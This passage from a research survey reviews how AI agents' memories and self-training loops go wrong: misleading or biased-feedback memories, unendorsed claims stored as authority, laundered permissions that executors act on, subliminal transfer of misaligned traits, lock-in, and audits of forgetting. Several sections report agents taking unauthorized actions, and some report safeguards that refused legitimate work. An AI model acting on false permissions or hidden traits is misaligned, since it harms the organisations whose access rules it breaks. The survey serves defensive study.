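| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% | 26% |

The effect was clearest in customer service, where GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100%. In sales, memory accounts for only part of the problem, because these models behaved unsafely about half the time without it. The reminder reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to 0% but left its rate in customer service at 100%. Claude's result shows that a model can read such a history without following it. Neither study measures how often real agents build up histories like these, since the researchers designed the histories to include a shortcut that had worked.

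Experience can also make an agent safer. The same 2026 report describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own instruction files. Four models became harder to trick into following malicious instructions when they used one agent's rewritten file. About a third of the 100 most popular posts on the site discussed safety, which may explain the improvement.

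### The effect of biased feedback

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without biased feedback. They gave nine models 191 cases, each with a memory that already mixed correct and misleading entries. The models answered three rounds of related requests, and the system stored each response for the next round. In the version with biased feedback, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized cautious answers.

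With this feedback, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 75% in the first round to 88% in the third. (The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round, but its detailed results average 75.4%.) Without it, the share rose from 76% to 80%. The eight-point gap in the third round measures the effect of feedback better than the rise from round to round does, because the later requests were probably harder. Two Qwen models became less safe over the three rounds even with no memory.

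The misleading entries the researchers had put in the memory did more harm than the feedback. On the question-answering cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27% of first-round questions without memory and 67% with it. *MemEvoBench* therefore provides stronger evidence that feedback worsens a contaminated memory than that a clean memory drifts by itself. Letting the models search the web and correct misleading entries helped considerably, reducing Gemini's unsafe answers from 80% to 30% in the third round with biased feedback.

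### How a remark becomes a fact

Permission errors can also arise without any reward. Consolidation can drop who made a claim and how sure they were, just as it drops the conditions under which a lesson holds. For example, a saleswoman tells the database agent that she thinks her team is now allowed to see salaries, and the agent's memory records that the sales team is allowed to see them.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, wrote 350 pairs of conversations to study how memories lose the source of a claim. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, preference or decision. In the other, the same claim comes from a tool, an outside document or the AI assistant, and the user never endorses it. Seven language models turned the conversations into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48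 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some unendorsed claims with more authority than they had, for example by recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. In the remaining combination, the model stored no unendorsed claims at all. On average, the models stored 26% of the unendorsed claims and gave about two-thirds of those too much authority.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied the loss of doubt with an agent that controls access to a company's systems. In the test closest to ordinary use, someone mentions early in a long conversation that an employee called Alice is an administrator, and Alice later loses that status. When the conversation included the change, two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated their records, and the agent granted none of the 16 requests it should have refused. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products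 kept a confident statement that Alice was an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

Kwon also put different wordings of a false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models. When the claim was stated flatly, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing it to a user or an official system made no difference, except that one model made fewer wrong grants when the claim came from a user. Adding "probably" reduced wrong grants to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. How confident the claim sounded affected the models' decisions more than its source did.

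Keeping the original wording therefore only partly solves the problem. Of the five models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the casual hedges in remarks stored word for word. An instruction to preserve the speaker's doubt when writing a memory worked better in Kwon's tests, reducing wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Telling the agent to distrust its memory also stopped wrong grants, but only because the agent then referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was right. With a reliable staff directory to consult, the three models tested made no wrong grants and no needless referrals. Because these scenarios are small and constructed, they show how such errors can happen but not how common they are.

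Labels worked better in a system by Zhan and colleagues, which marked each memory as authorized if its main source was the user, attested if it was the assistant, and unendorsed if it was a tool. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. Kwon found that agents often ignored a bare "unverified" tag. This may be because the tag left the agent to decide how to use a memory, while Zhan's labels specified what it could be used for.

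### Permissions that nobody gave

Permissions also change, so a memory of them has to be updated. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduced EAL-Bench to test this. A "writer" model reads a company's records and maintains a memory of who may do what. An "executor" model sees only that memory and decides whether to make a purchase, change a computer system or place a trade. A program that tracks the true permissions then checks the action.

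In one example, a buyer has permission to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and an approver later restricts this to lunches. The purchasing system then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". Although this listing doesn't grant permission, the writer adds refreshments to the buyer's stored permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

The main results average three business areas, seven writers and two executors:

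| How the writer maintained its memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated as records arrived | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated as records arrived | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt regularly from the full history | 4.3% | 96.0% |

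As with lessons, repeated updating caused most of the errors. In the worst area, structured memories contained false permissions for 45.4% of unauthorized requests. When a memory contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers replaced those memories with accurate ones, the executors carried out only 1 of 390 unauthorized requests. A more careful executor would help little, because the memory it reads gives it no reason to refuse.

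Records of an agent's own actions can also turn into permissions. After each decision, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the company's records stating what the executor had done, and the writer updated its memory from that line. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permissions based solely on these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had neutral content. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points. The larger effect was on legitimate work, which fell 14.3 points below the comparison group.

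Two safeguards reduced unauthorized actions but also blocked many legitimate ones. The first kept a stored permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the rule also deleted valid permissions that happened to cite a colleague. With the second, the writer only extracted changes from each new record, and a program applied them to the memory. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3% and legitimate ones from 93.0% to 68.6%, mainly because the writer missed some of the changes. In finance, with either safeguard, the agent carried out fewer than 30% of legitimate requests.

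Rebuilding the memory from the full history avoids this problem, but the writer must read up to three times as much text. The benefit can disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, the agent carried out 2.5% of unauthorized requests when the last memory update was a rebuild, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Instructing the writer to record only permissions from authorized approvers reduced unauthorized actions in finance from 45.9% to 11.8%. In cybersecurity, the same instruction raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%, because writers there more often failed to save genuine changes and the instruction made those failures more common. The histories are synthetic and deliberately include difficult cases, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

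### Traits hidden in clean data

A person can find a false permission by reading the memory. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, leaves nothing comparable to read. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
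2. Discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained on a teacher's number lists can pick up more serious traits than a habit of saying "cat". In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on lists from a teacher with a malicious instruction gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time. Penalizing movement toward the trait during training reduced this to 6.45%. Each list has a tiny effect. How strongly a list reflected the teacher's instruction barely predicted the effect of training on that list alone (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27), but it predicted the change over 200 training steps well (0.77 to 0.85). Inspecting examples one at a time would therefore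 reveal little.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights and training data, so sharing a base model helps but isn't necessary. All their models were small, so the dispute remains open for larger ones.

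In self-training, the model that writes the traces and the model that learns from them usually start from the same base model, which makes habits more likely to transfer. STaR passes only text from one round to the next, but subliminal learning suggests that a habit can transfer without being visible in that text. Checking answers against a key wouldn't stop this. Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed transfer when the student wrote the text and a biased teacher scored every token, a setup similar to self-distillation.

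Subliminal learning can only pass on a trait the teacher already has. Liu, Dong and colleagues prove that the average signal in the teacher's data equals the divergence between what the teacher writes with its special instruction and what it writes without it, so there is no signal if the two are the same. In self-training, the difference would have to come from elsewhere, such as an earlier round of training or a hidden instruction like the one in the experiment with perfect labels. In that experiment, though, the visible reasoning probably carried the effect. All these experiments started with a trait that researchers had deliberately given the teacher, so they don't show that an accidental trait would survive round after round of training on worked solutions.

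## Lock-in: when an early accident becomes permanent

Lock-in occurs when an early accident still determines a system's behaviour and ordinary further experience does not correct it. Suppose the first employee to ask a database agent about revenue doesn't say whether to include sales tax. The agent happens to include it, stores the query and reuses it for the next revenue question. A year later, every revenue figure it reports includes the tax. If the first query had left the tax out, the later ones would have too.

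A system that has learned the right answer stops changing, just as a locked-in one does, so a settled habit doesn't prove lock-in. Comparing many copies of an agent with different early luck can distinguish the two. If all the copies learn the correct join, they learned it from the evidence, but if each settles on its own habit, the habits came from luck and the agents are locked in. The database agent's error rate stays raised, but this isn't lock-in, because its share of wrong entries approaches 0.45 from any starting point. Ordinary forgetting differs from both, since a system that loses a skill can regain it with practice.

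An accident can also become permanent without being an error. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) describes a group of agents that learned while working through hard mathematics problems. They specialised to about the same degree in three runs, but a different agent became the main specialist each time. If the agents start out alike, it hardly matters which one becomes the main specialist.

### Copying one past decision

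Lock-in is easiest to see when there is no correct answer. For example, an agent might decide applications for small grants that are all identical and borderline, so that either decision is defensible. For each application, the agent retrieves one past decision at random, copies it and stores the result. Its memory starts with one approval and one rejection.

In the process mathematicians call Pólya's urn, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one red and one black ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the share of red balls always settles, but at a random level. With this starting mix, the level is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two agents with the same rule and the same applications might end up approving 12% and 91% of them. Pemantle notes that economists call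 this lock-in.

The first few decisions matter most. If the agent approves the first application, its long-run approval rate has a 75% chance of being above one half. The first ten decisions account for 83% of the eventual variance between runs.

An auditor can't detect the accident from the records of a single run. Pemantle shows that any two sequences of draws of the same length with the same number of red balls are equally likely, so the order of the draws carries no information. An agent that has settled at approving 70% of applications produces the same kind of log as one with a fixed policy of approving 70% at random. An auditor who compared this year's decisions with last year's would find them consistent.

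A developer might try to make the agent steadier by having it retrieve three past decisions and copy the majority. If the share of approvals is *x*, the chance of another approval is then

*f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

When the share is 60%, the agent approves the next application with probability 65%, and when the share is 80%, the probability is 90%. Any lead tends to grow, and the share ends at 0% or 100%. The agent now treats every application alike, but whether it approves or rejects them all depends on luck.

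For any *f*, the share tends to rise where *f*(*x*) is above *x* and to fall where it is below. Under plain copying, *f*(*x*) equals *x* everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. If *f* starts above *x* and crosses it only once, every run ends at the crossing point, so there is no lock-in. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews these generalised urns, including models of algorithmic decisions that change the data used for later decisions.

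### How slowly outside review works

Now suppose that human reviewers decide a randomly chosen fraction *r* of the applications, that they approve half of them, and that their decisions also go into the memory. Then *f*(*x*) = *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)*x*, which crosses *x* only at one half. In principle the early accident no longer lasts for ever. But after *n* cases, the expected bias has shrunk only in proportion to *n*^(−*r*):

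| Share of cases that reviewers decide | Total cases needed to halve the bias |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10³⁰ times as many |
| 10% | about 1,000 times as many |
| 25% | 16 times as many |
| 50% | 4 times as many |

If reviewers decide one case in ten and the agent has approved 80% of its first 1,000 cases, its bias of 30 points toward approval will on average take about a million cases to fall to 15. *Universality of Noise Reinforced Brownian Motions* (Bertoin, 2020) proves a result that covers this process when reviewers decide fewer than half the cases. The bias multiplied by *n*^*r* approaches a random value that generally isn't zero, so individual runs recover as slowly as the average does.

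The urn illustrates lock-in but does not model a real agent. Real agents retrieve similar cases instead of random ones, their cases vary, and a language model has its own biases. Those biases would act like the reviewers, pulling every run toward the same rate, whether or not that rate is good.

Similar patterns occur in practice. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) used urns to analyse software that decides where to send police and learns from the results. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of AI agents that discovered in June 2026 that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to help each other pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory, so habits could persist only through the wiki. The pages came to differ from one another, though each was internally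 consistent. Simple models of copying, each with one adjustable number, reproduced this pattern, so copying is enough to explain it, though other processes might produce similar pages.

### Options that never get a second trial

A system can also lock in an error by giving up on a good option. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an automated search at Meta. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote the harness of a smaller model that answers questions about videos. A harness is the program around a model that controls what the model sees and which tools run. The search compared each new version with the best one so far on the same 450 questions, and Claude kept notes on what to try next.

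In one run, a version that showed the model 32 frames of each video instead of 16 got ten fewer questions right than the champion. Claude recorded the frame count as "MINED OUT", and no later version went above 16. In another run, a similar version lost by 12 questions, but a milder one with about 18 frames happened to win by ten. Claude did not rule out using more frames in that run, which finished with 67.3% accuracy on new questions, compared with 64.8% for the first. Across 12 runs, accuracy averaged 67.6% when the final version used more frames and 64.9% when it didn't.

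Suppose an option would truly raise accuracy by Δ points. Its first test shows Δ − ω + ε, where ε is random error with standard deviation σ. The penalty ω arises because the champion has the highest score of many versions, and the highest score usually owes something to luck. If the result is above zero, the search continues with the option. Otherwise the search reconsiders it with probability ρ. The probability of losing the option is therefore

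*P* = Φ((ω − Δ)/σ)(1 − ρ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For extra frames, Lin and colleagues estimated Δ = 0.65, ω = 1.01, σ = 1.65 and ρ = 0.076. The option then fails its first test 58.5% of the time, and the search loses it in 54% of runs. Without the penalty ω, the figure would be 32%. In reality, six of the 12 runs never adopted more frames. This fits the estimate of 54%, but 12 runs are too few to rule out 32%.

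The errors persist because the search usually stops testing an option after an unlucky result. After a lucky result, it keeps testing the option and gathers evidence that could correct the mistake. The search built on 77% of the versions that beat the champion but only about 8% of the others. Yet 37% of the losing versions that the researchers also tried on new questions did better than the champion.

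A lucky early win can also waste effort. In the run where the system gave up on extra frames, a method for re-ranking frames became the champion early on by four questions. All 105 later versions were variants of it, and 96% of them failed to beat the champion.

Some searches don't get stuck like this. *M⋆* (2026) describes a method that evolves programs for managing an agent's memory, and 14 of its 15 runs beat the best fixed alternative. The runs' scores varied by 10% or less, but different designs can produce similar scores.

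### How readily language models settle

Simple gambling tasks show that a language model may need very little evidence before it commits to a choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times in a row. Each planet yielded gold on 25% of visits, so neither was a better choice. The models almost always started with X. At the least random settings, they then chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. At those settings, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time after finding nothing. People in earlier research had split their visits about evenly.

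This rigidity does no harm when the options are equal, and little when one is clearly better. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better one on at least 95% of visits. Models have more trouble when one option is only slightly better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent give each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually committed to one helper within a few rounds. In many runs they chose the weaker helper and never switched.

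More complex tasks produce similar failures. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyses 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and finds insufficient exploration in 38. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave agents a limited number of noisy measurements. In one check with revised instructions, the agents used at least 74.8% of these measurements on candidates they had already tested, compared with 24% for a simple guessing rule. Some retesting is sensible when measurements are noisy, since it is the only way to correct an unlucky first result, but the agents left too few measurements for new candidates.

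### Whether biases grow from round to round

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on their own writing strengthens their biases. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as flattery, cynicism about people or a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". They then trained each generation on answers from the one before, restarting from the original weights every time. The traits mostly faded or stayed level.

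When the models wrote documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above its starting level. Where growth did occur, it was sensitive to small changes. With answers as the training data, one trait grew from 24 starting examples but faded from 26, and none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth. The text also tended to become less coherent as a trait grew, and one such model ended up writing mostly emojis.

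The results differed for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour chosen responses over rejected ones. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each round continued training the same model, pushing it further from the original, instead of training a fresh model to imitate the last one. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, while the text often stayed coherent. The set-up exaggerates by assuming that users always prefer the newest model's answers, but users may well keep rewarding flattery.

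These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a political bias did grow as GPT-2 trained on its own articles. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports no amplification after training on mathematics or everyday questions, because on safety prompts a judge preferred the trained model's answers exactly half the time. The figure rose to 63% after training on the safety prompts themselves, apparently because the model's existing caution grew stronger. However, a judge's overall preference is a crude measure of bias.

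A bias can become locked in without growing. In some of Roe and colleagues' runs, a trait stayed level for 20 rounds, much as the grant agent's approval rate stays wherever the early cases left it. Evidence against runaway growth therefore doesn't show that early accidents fade.

### Losing the alternatives

Lock-in becomes harder to reverse once a model stops producing alternatives. In the earlier voting example, ten updates reduced the right answer from 30% of attempts to 0.06%. If someone then used an answer key to reward right answers, the model would need about 1,700 attempts, on average, to produce one. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls this kind of narrowing "selection-induced diversity collapse".

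A loss of variety can be harmless. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a system that writes programs to solve coloured-grid puzzles. The variety of its programs fell steadily on puzzles it had solved but held up on those it hadn't. The decline on solved puzzles is expected, because a system that has a working program needs few others. Losing variety is dangerous when the system's preferred answer is wrong.

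Variety in the questions matters too. In the R-Zero method, a model invents and solves its own mathematics problems. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), the average score of a four-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. *R-Diverse* penalises problems that repeat earlier ones or exercise the same skills in different words. With these penalties, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6.

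Several models can also preserve more variety than one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of small models, which then trained on their combined output. A single model predicted text best at first, but four did best over ten rounds, and the best number of models continued to increase with more rounds.

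### Forcing the system to explore

The formula for abandoned options suggests some fixes. Lin and colleagues estimate that reconsidering half of all rejected options would reduce the chance of losing the extra frames from 54% to 29%, while using four times as many test questions would reduce it only to 40%. Comparing each new version with the one it was based on, instead of with the lucky champion, would remove the penalty.

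Their improved system begins with tests that run regardless of earlier results. Each round removes one component of the harness and roughly doubles or halves the use of another. Accuracy on new questions from one of the benchmarks rose from 66.5% to 70.1%. The system also hid the test questions from Claude and developed components separately, so the gain can't be credited to the early tests alone.

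Adding randomness is a poor substitute. At the most random setting, Gemini 2.5 visited the better planet only 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its average number of finds fell from 74 to 50. Prompting isn't reliable either. When Choi and colleagues told agents to balance exploring with using what they knew, the agents often did worse than choosing helpers at random. Adding a bonus to each helper's estimated value did work, with larger bonuses for helpers the agent knows less about. In a simplified theoretical model, this rule's total loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than √*T* log *T*. Always choosing the helper with the best average so far loses an amount proportional to *T* on one example that Choi and colleagues constructed.

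Exploration helps only if the agent can learn from a trial's result whether the option was good. The grant agent could approve applications it would normally reject, but it couldn't learn from the outcomes which decisions were right. A lenient self-grader has a similar problem, because it evaluates a new trial with the same faulty judgment it applied to the first.

### Restarting from the original weights

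Roe and colleagues mostly eliminated the growth in these traits by starting each round of preference training from the original model. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, it stopped growing after the second round.

A restart doesn't clean the text that passes to the next round. *Break Step* (2026) describes training loops that restarted in every generation, as STaR did. Vocabulary still became less varied, faster in some models than in others. These runs reused the same random seed in each generation, which may explain part of the loss. Restarting has no effect on an agent that learns through its memory. The grant agent's weights never changed, so a fresh copy with the same records would continue at the same approval rate.

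### Bringing in outside data

Outside data can correct an accident that the system's own records can't, if it makes up enough of what the system learns from. Review works so slowly in the urn because the agent keeps every old decision. If a model instead trained each round on only the newest decisions, and reviewers made a tenth of them, its expected bias would shrink by 10% per round and halve in about seven rounds. However, discarding old data may also remove rare but correct cases.

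Early review helps far more than late review when the agent's memory keeps every past case. Suppose reviewers have time to decide 100 of the first 1,000 grant applications, and would approve half. With no review, the agent's approval rate after 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs. Spreading the 100 reviews at random reduces this to about 18 points. If the reviewers decide the first 100 cases and the agent copies from then on, it is about 7 points. If reviewers instead kept deciding one case in ten, it would take more than 15 million cases to reach 7 points.

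Early review makes the first decisions in the agent's memory less accidental, but the agent still copies them. If the first reviewers were too strict, or the grant rules change in the second year, the approval rate will stay near its old level until new decisions outnumber the old ones.

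## Measuring what a round of learning gained and lost

Average accuracy can rise even as a model starts failing many problems it used to solve. If a model solves 50 of 100 problems before a round of learning and 55 afterwards, it may have gained five and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 25. After GPT-5.4 rewrote its lessons, it also failed problems it had previously solved, though its average barely changed.

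A model can lose the ability to solve a problem even when its training data contains no errors. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group. Once every attempt at a problem succeeds, none is above average, so the problem stops influencing the training. Updates from other problems still change the weights, and if they make the model worse at this one, nothing corrects it.

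A developer's training statistics may leave out the problems that a model has become worse at solving. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers retired some tasks from training. Over 150 further training steps, the agent's average reward on the retired tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85, but the training statistic covered only tasks still in use. Part of the drop came from answers that broke the required format or ran too long.

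Such losses aren't inevitable. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model solved 33 of 300 problems that it couldn't solve before, and lost only one. However, a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts passed, so a problem whose success rate fell from 90% to 10% would still count as solved.

### Building the audit

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, developed a more careful way to count gains and losses. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, for three rounds of 256 problems each. One copy learned as in STaR, from its own solutions that matched the answer key. Another learned from its own solutions that matched the majority vote of eight attempts. For comparison, a further copy learned from an outside teacher, the much larger model gpt-oss-120b, whose solutions also had to match the key. The audit has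 four steps:

1. Have the model attempt every test problem 128 times before training and again after each round, and record the share of right answers.
2. Enter each problem in a ledger as learned, lost or unchanged.
3. Put an unchanged copy of the model, the frozen control, through the same evaluation, and count the gains and losses it appears to make.
4. For problems the model rarely solves, compare the trained model with all the evaluations of the untrained model combined.

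In the ledger, a problem counts as solved if its success rate is above 59% and as unsolved if it is below 41%. In between, it keeps its previous status. These limits are two standard errors from 50%, so a problem with a success rate near 50% seldom switches status by chance. Before training, problems have no previous status, so the cut-off is 50%.

The frozen control is the untrained model, so any problems it appears to learn or lose are noise. When Xu and colleagues compared two evaluations of it on their main set of 1,163 problems, it appeared to learn four and lose five. But they had evaluated each trained model four times, and with more evaluations, a problem's status is more likely to change by chance. With four evaluations, the frozen control typically appeared to learn ten and lose eight.

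Every training run starts by evaluating the same untrained model, so these evaluations can be combined without running any more. For 60 problems from the AIME competition, the team had 11 such evaluations, or 1,408 attempts per problem. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in those attempts and the trained model solves it once in 128. If training had changed nothing, a single success among all 1,536 attempts would have an 8% chance of coming from the trained model, so it is weak evidence that training helped. Two successes would both come from the trained model only 0.7% of the time.

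The audit makes this calculation for every problem, with a correction for testing 60 problems at once. As a check, the team treated each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improvements in any of them.

### What the ledger showed

| Training | Problems learned | Problems lost | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen control) | 10 | 8 | about 55% |
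| STaR | 149 | 106 | 55.0% to 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% to 59.0% |

STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but the trained model no longer solved 106 problems that the untrained model had solved. The untrained model had solved only about 700 of the 1,163 problems, so roughly 15% of those were lost.

Most of these losses were large. Across 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's success rate differed by more than 23.4 points. More than half of STaR's losses (58) and about two-thirds of the majority vote's (60) were larger than that.

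One lost problem asks the model to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The model answered correctly in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training and in 8 of 128 afterward. Xu and colleagues print one solution from each version. Both correctly write 11000111, but the trained model counts six ones instead of five. The resulting wrong answer had become its most common one, so it would have counted as correct in the next vote.

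Some gains were just as ordinary. Another problem requires adding 239, 174 and 83 marbles, which makes 496. The untrained model often answered 500 and was correct in 24 of 128 attempts, but after STaR it was correct in all 128.

### Problems the model rarely solved

To look for new abilities, Xu and colleagues examined 22 AIME problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the teacher's solutions improved the model's performance on 8 to 11 of them, depending on the run. Self-training improved it on 0 to 2, whether it used an answer key, a majority vote, or reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the vote. The teacher's solutions also helped more overall, but they had an extra effect on rarely solved problems even after the researchers adjusted for this overall advantage. This fits the idea that self-training mostly sharpens abilities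 a model already has.

There is much less evidence about entirely new abilities. The untrained model had never solved ten of the 22 problems. Training with the teacher improved results on five of these and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper states that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts. This contradicts its detailed results, which list two improvements on these problems, each requiring at least two successes.

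### One method, different results

Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of self-training three times, changing only random choices such as the order of the training examples. They compared the runs on 175 of the main problems:

| Run | STaR learned | STaR lost | Majority vote learned | Majority vote lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 29 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 18 | 24 |

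STaR gained more problems than it lost in every run. The majority vote did so only in the first of its three runs, and its average accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. A developer who had done only one run could have concluded either that the majority vote helped or that it hurt.

Error bars from a single run would not have shown this. In the first majority-vote run on the full set, the error bars for the ratio of lost to learned problems ran from 0.46 to 0.79, but the estimates from the three runs ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. Measuring a method's effect therefore requires repeated runs, as does detecting lock-in.

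The reinforcement-learning version was even less stable. When it trained on the harder problems the team used for the AIME comparison, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds. In one of these runs, the votes were becoming more accurate before it collapsed, even though rewarding agreement can reinforce wrong answers. Between the first and second rounds, the share of correct votes rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the share of attempts agreeing with the vote rose from 78% to 86%. After the next update, 96% of the model's test answers hit the length limit, up from 47%, and its accuracy fell from 29.5% to 9.0%.

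In another run, the votes got worse along with the model, so they don't reliably show when to stop. Answer length and accuracy on separate problems were clearer warning signs.

### Measurement traps

A simpler audit would record one answer per problem, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. In practice, the answers vary between runs, though in theory they shouldn't. On 200 problems from the MATH-500 test, a model evaluated twice with no training in between appeared to lose nine problems and learn six. With 128 attempts per problem, it appeared to lose one and learn none.

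The main cause is that servers process requests in batches. The batch affects how the computer rounds its calculations. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

The usual test for new ability has a similar flaw. It counts a problem as newly reachable if the model never solved it in 128 attempts before training and solves it at least once afterwards. An untrained model compared with itself "gained" 7 of the 25 problems it had missed, a score of 0.28. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. In one of the seven cases, the model usually divided by 32,767 instead of 32,768 and happened to avoid the mistake once.

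Requiring two right answers does not fully solve this. It reduced the score in that comparison to zero, but the average across all 110 possible comparisons between untrained evaluations was 0.058, higher than the 0.048 that one majority-vote model scored. A noise floor measured once can therefore be badly wrong. With four evaluations, the estimate could still fall anywhere between 0.022 and 0.098, and it took nine evaluations to settle.

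A length limit can also make a change of style look like a loss of ability. On the main problem set, the model trained on the teacher's solutions appeared to lose 177 problems and learn 161. It had picked up the teacher's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after the first round. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though this probably overstates the improvement because easier problems take fewer words and are more likely to be finished.

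Small samples can produce false alarms about safety too. In a test with ten harmful requests, the STaR model's refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points. Three repeats with 50 requests on the same saved models showed falls of 5, 1 and 0.5 points. The larger test still can't rule out a real change of several points.

### How far the results extend

Xu and colleagues designed the main problem set to reveal losses. They screened 10,999 problems and chose 1,163 that the model solved about half the time, because a small change can raise or lower the success rate on these. They then measured the starting success rates again so that luck in the screening couldn't create false gains or losses. On the more ordinary MATH-500 sample, STaR learned two of 200 problems and lost one, and the frozen control typically lost one as well. The 106 losses on the main set therefore show that substantial damage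 can occur while the average rises, but they don't show how much a model forgets in ordinary use.

All the main results come from one model family and three short rounds of training, about 270 updates in total, which trained LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. Longer training might add abilities that these runs didn't, or do more damage. The model had probably seen the main problems during its original training, so some losses may come from updates disturbing memorised answers.

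Sampling accounts for most of the cost. Four evaluations of 1,163 problems, with 128 attempts per problem, require about 600,000 answers. The three main audits cost $1,465 in total.

### Auditing a memory

A developer can check whether an agent's lessons help at all by testing the agent with them and then with its memory switched off. Testing it with the raw episodes behind the lessons shows whether rewriting those episodes as lessons was worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues recommend the raw-episode comparison as a standard check, and *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test for software agents, includes both comparisons.

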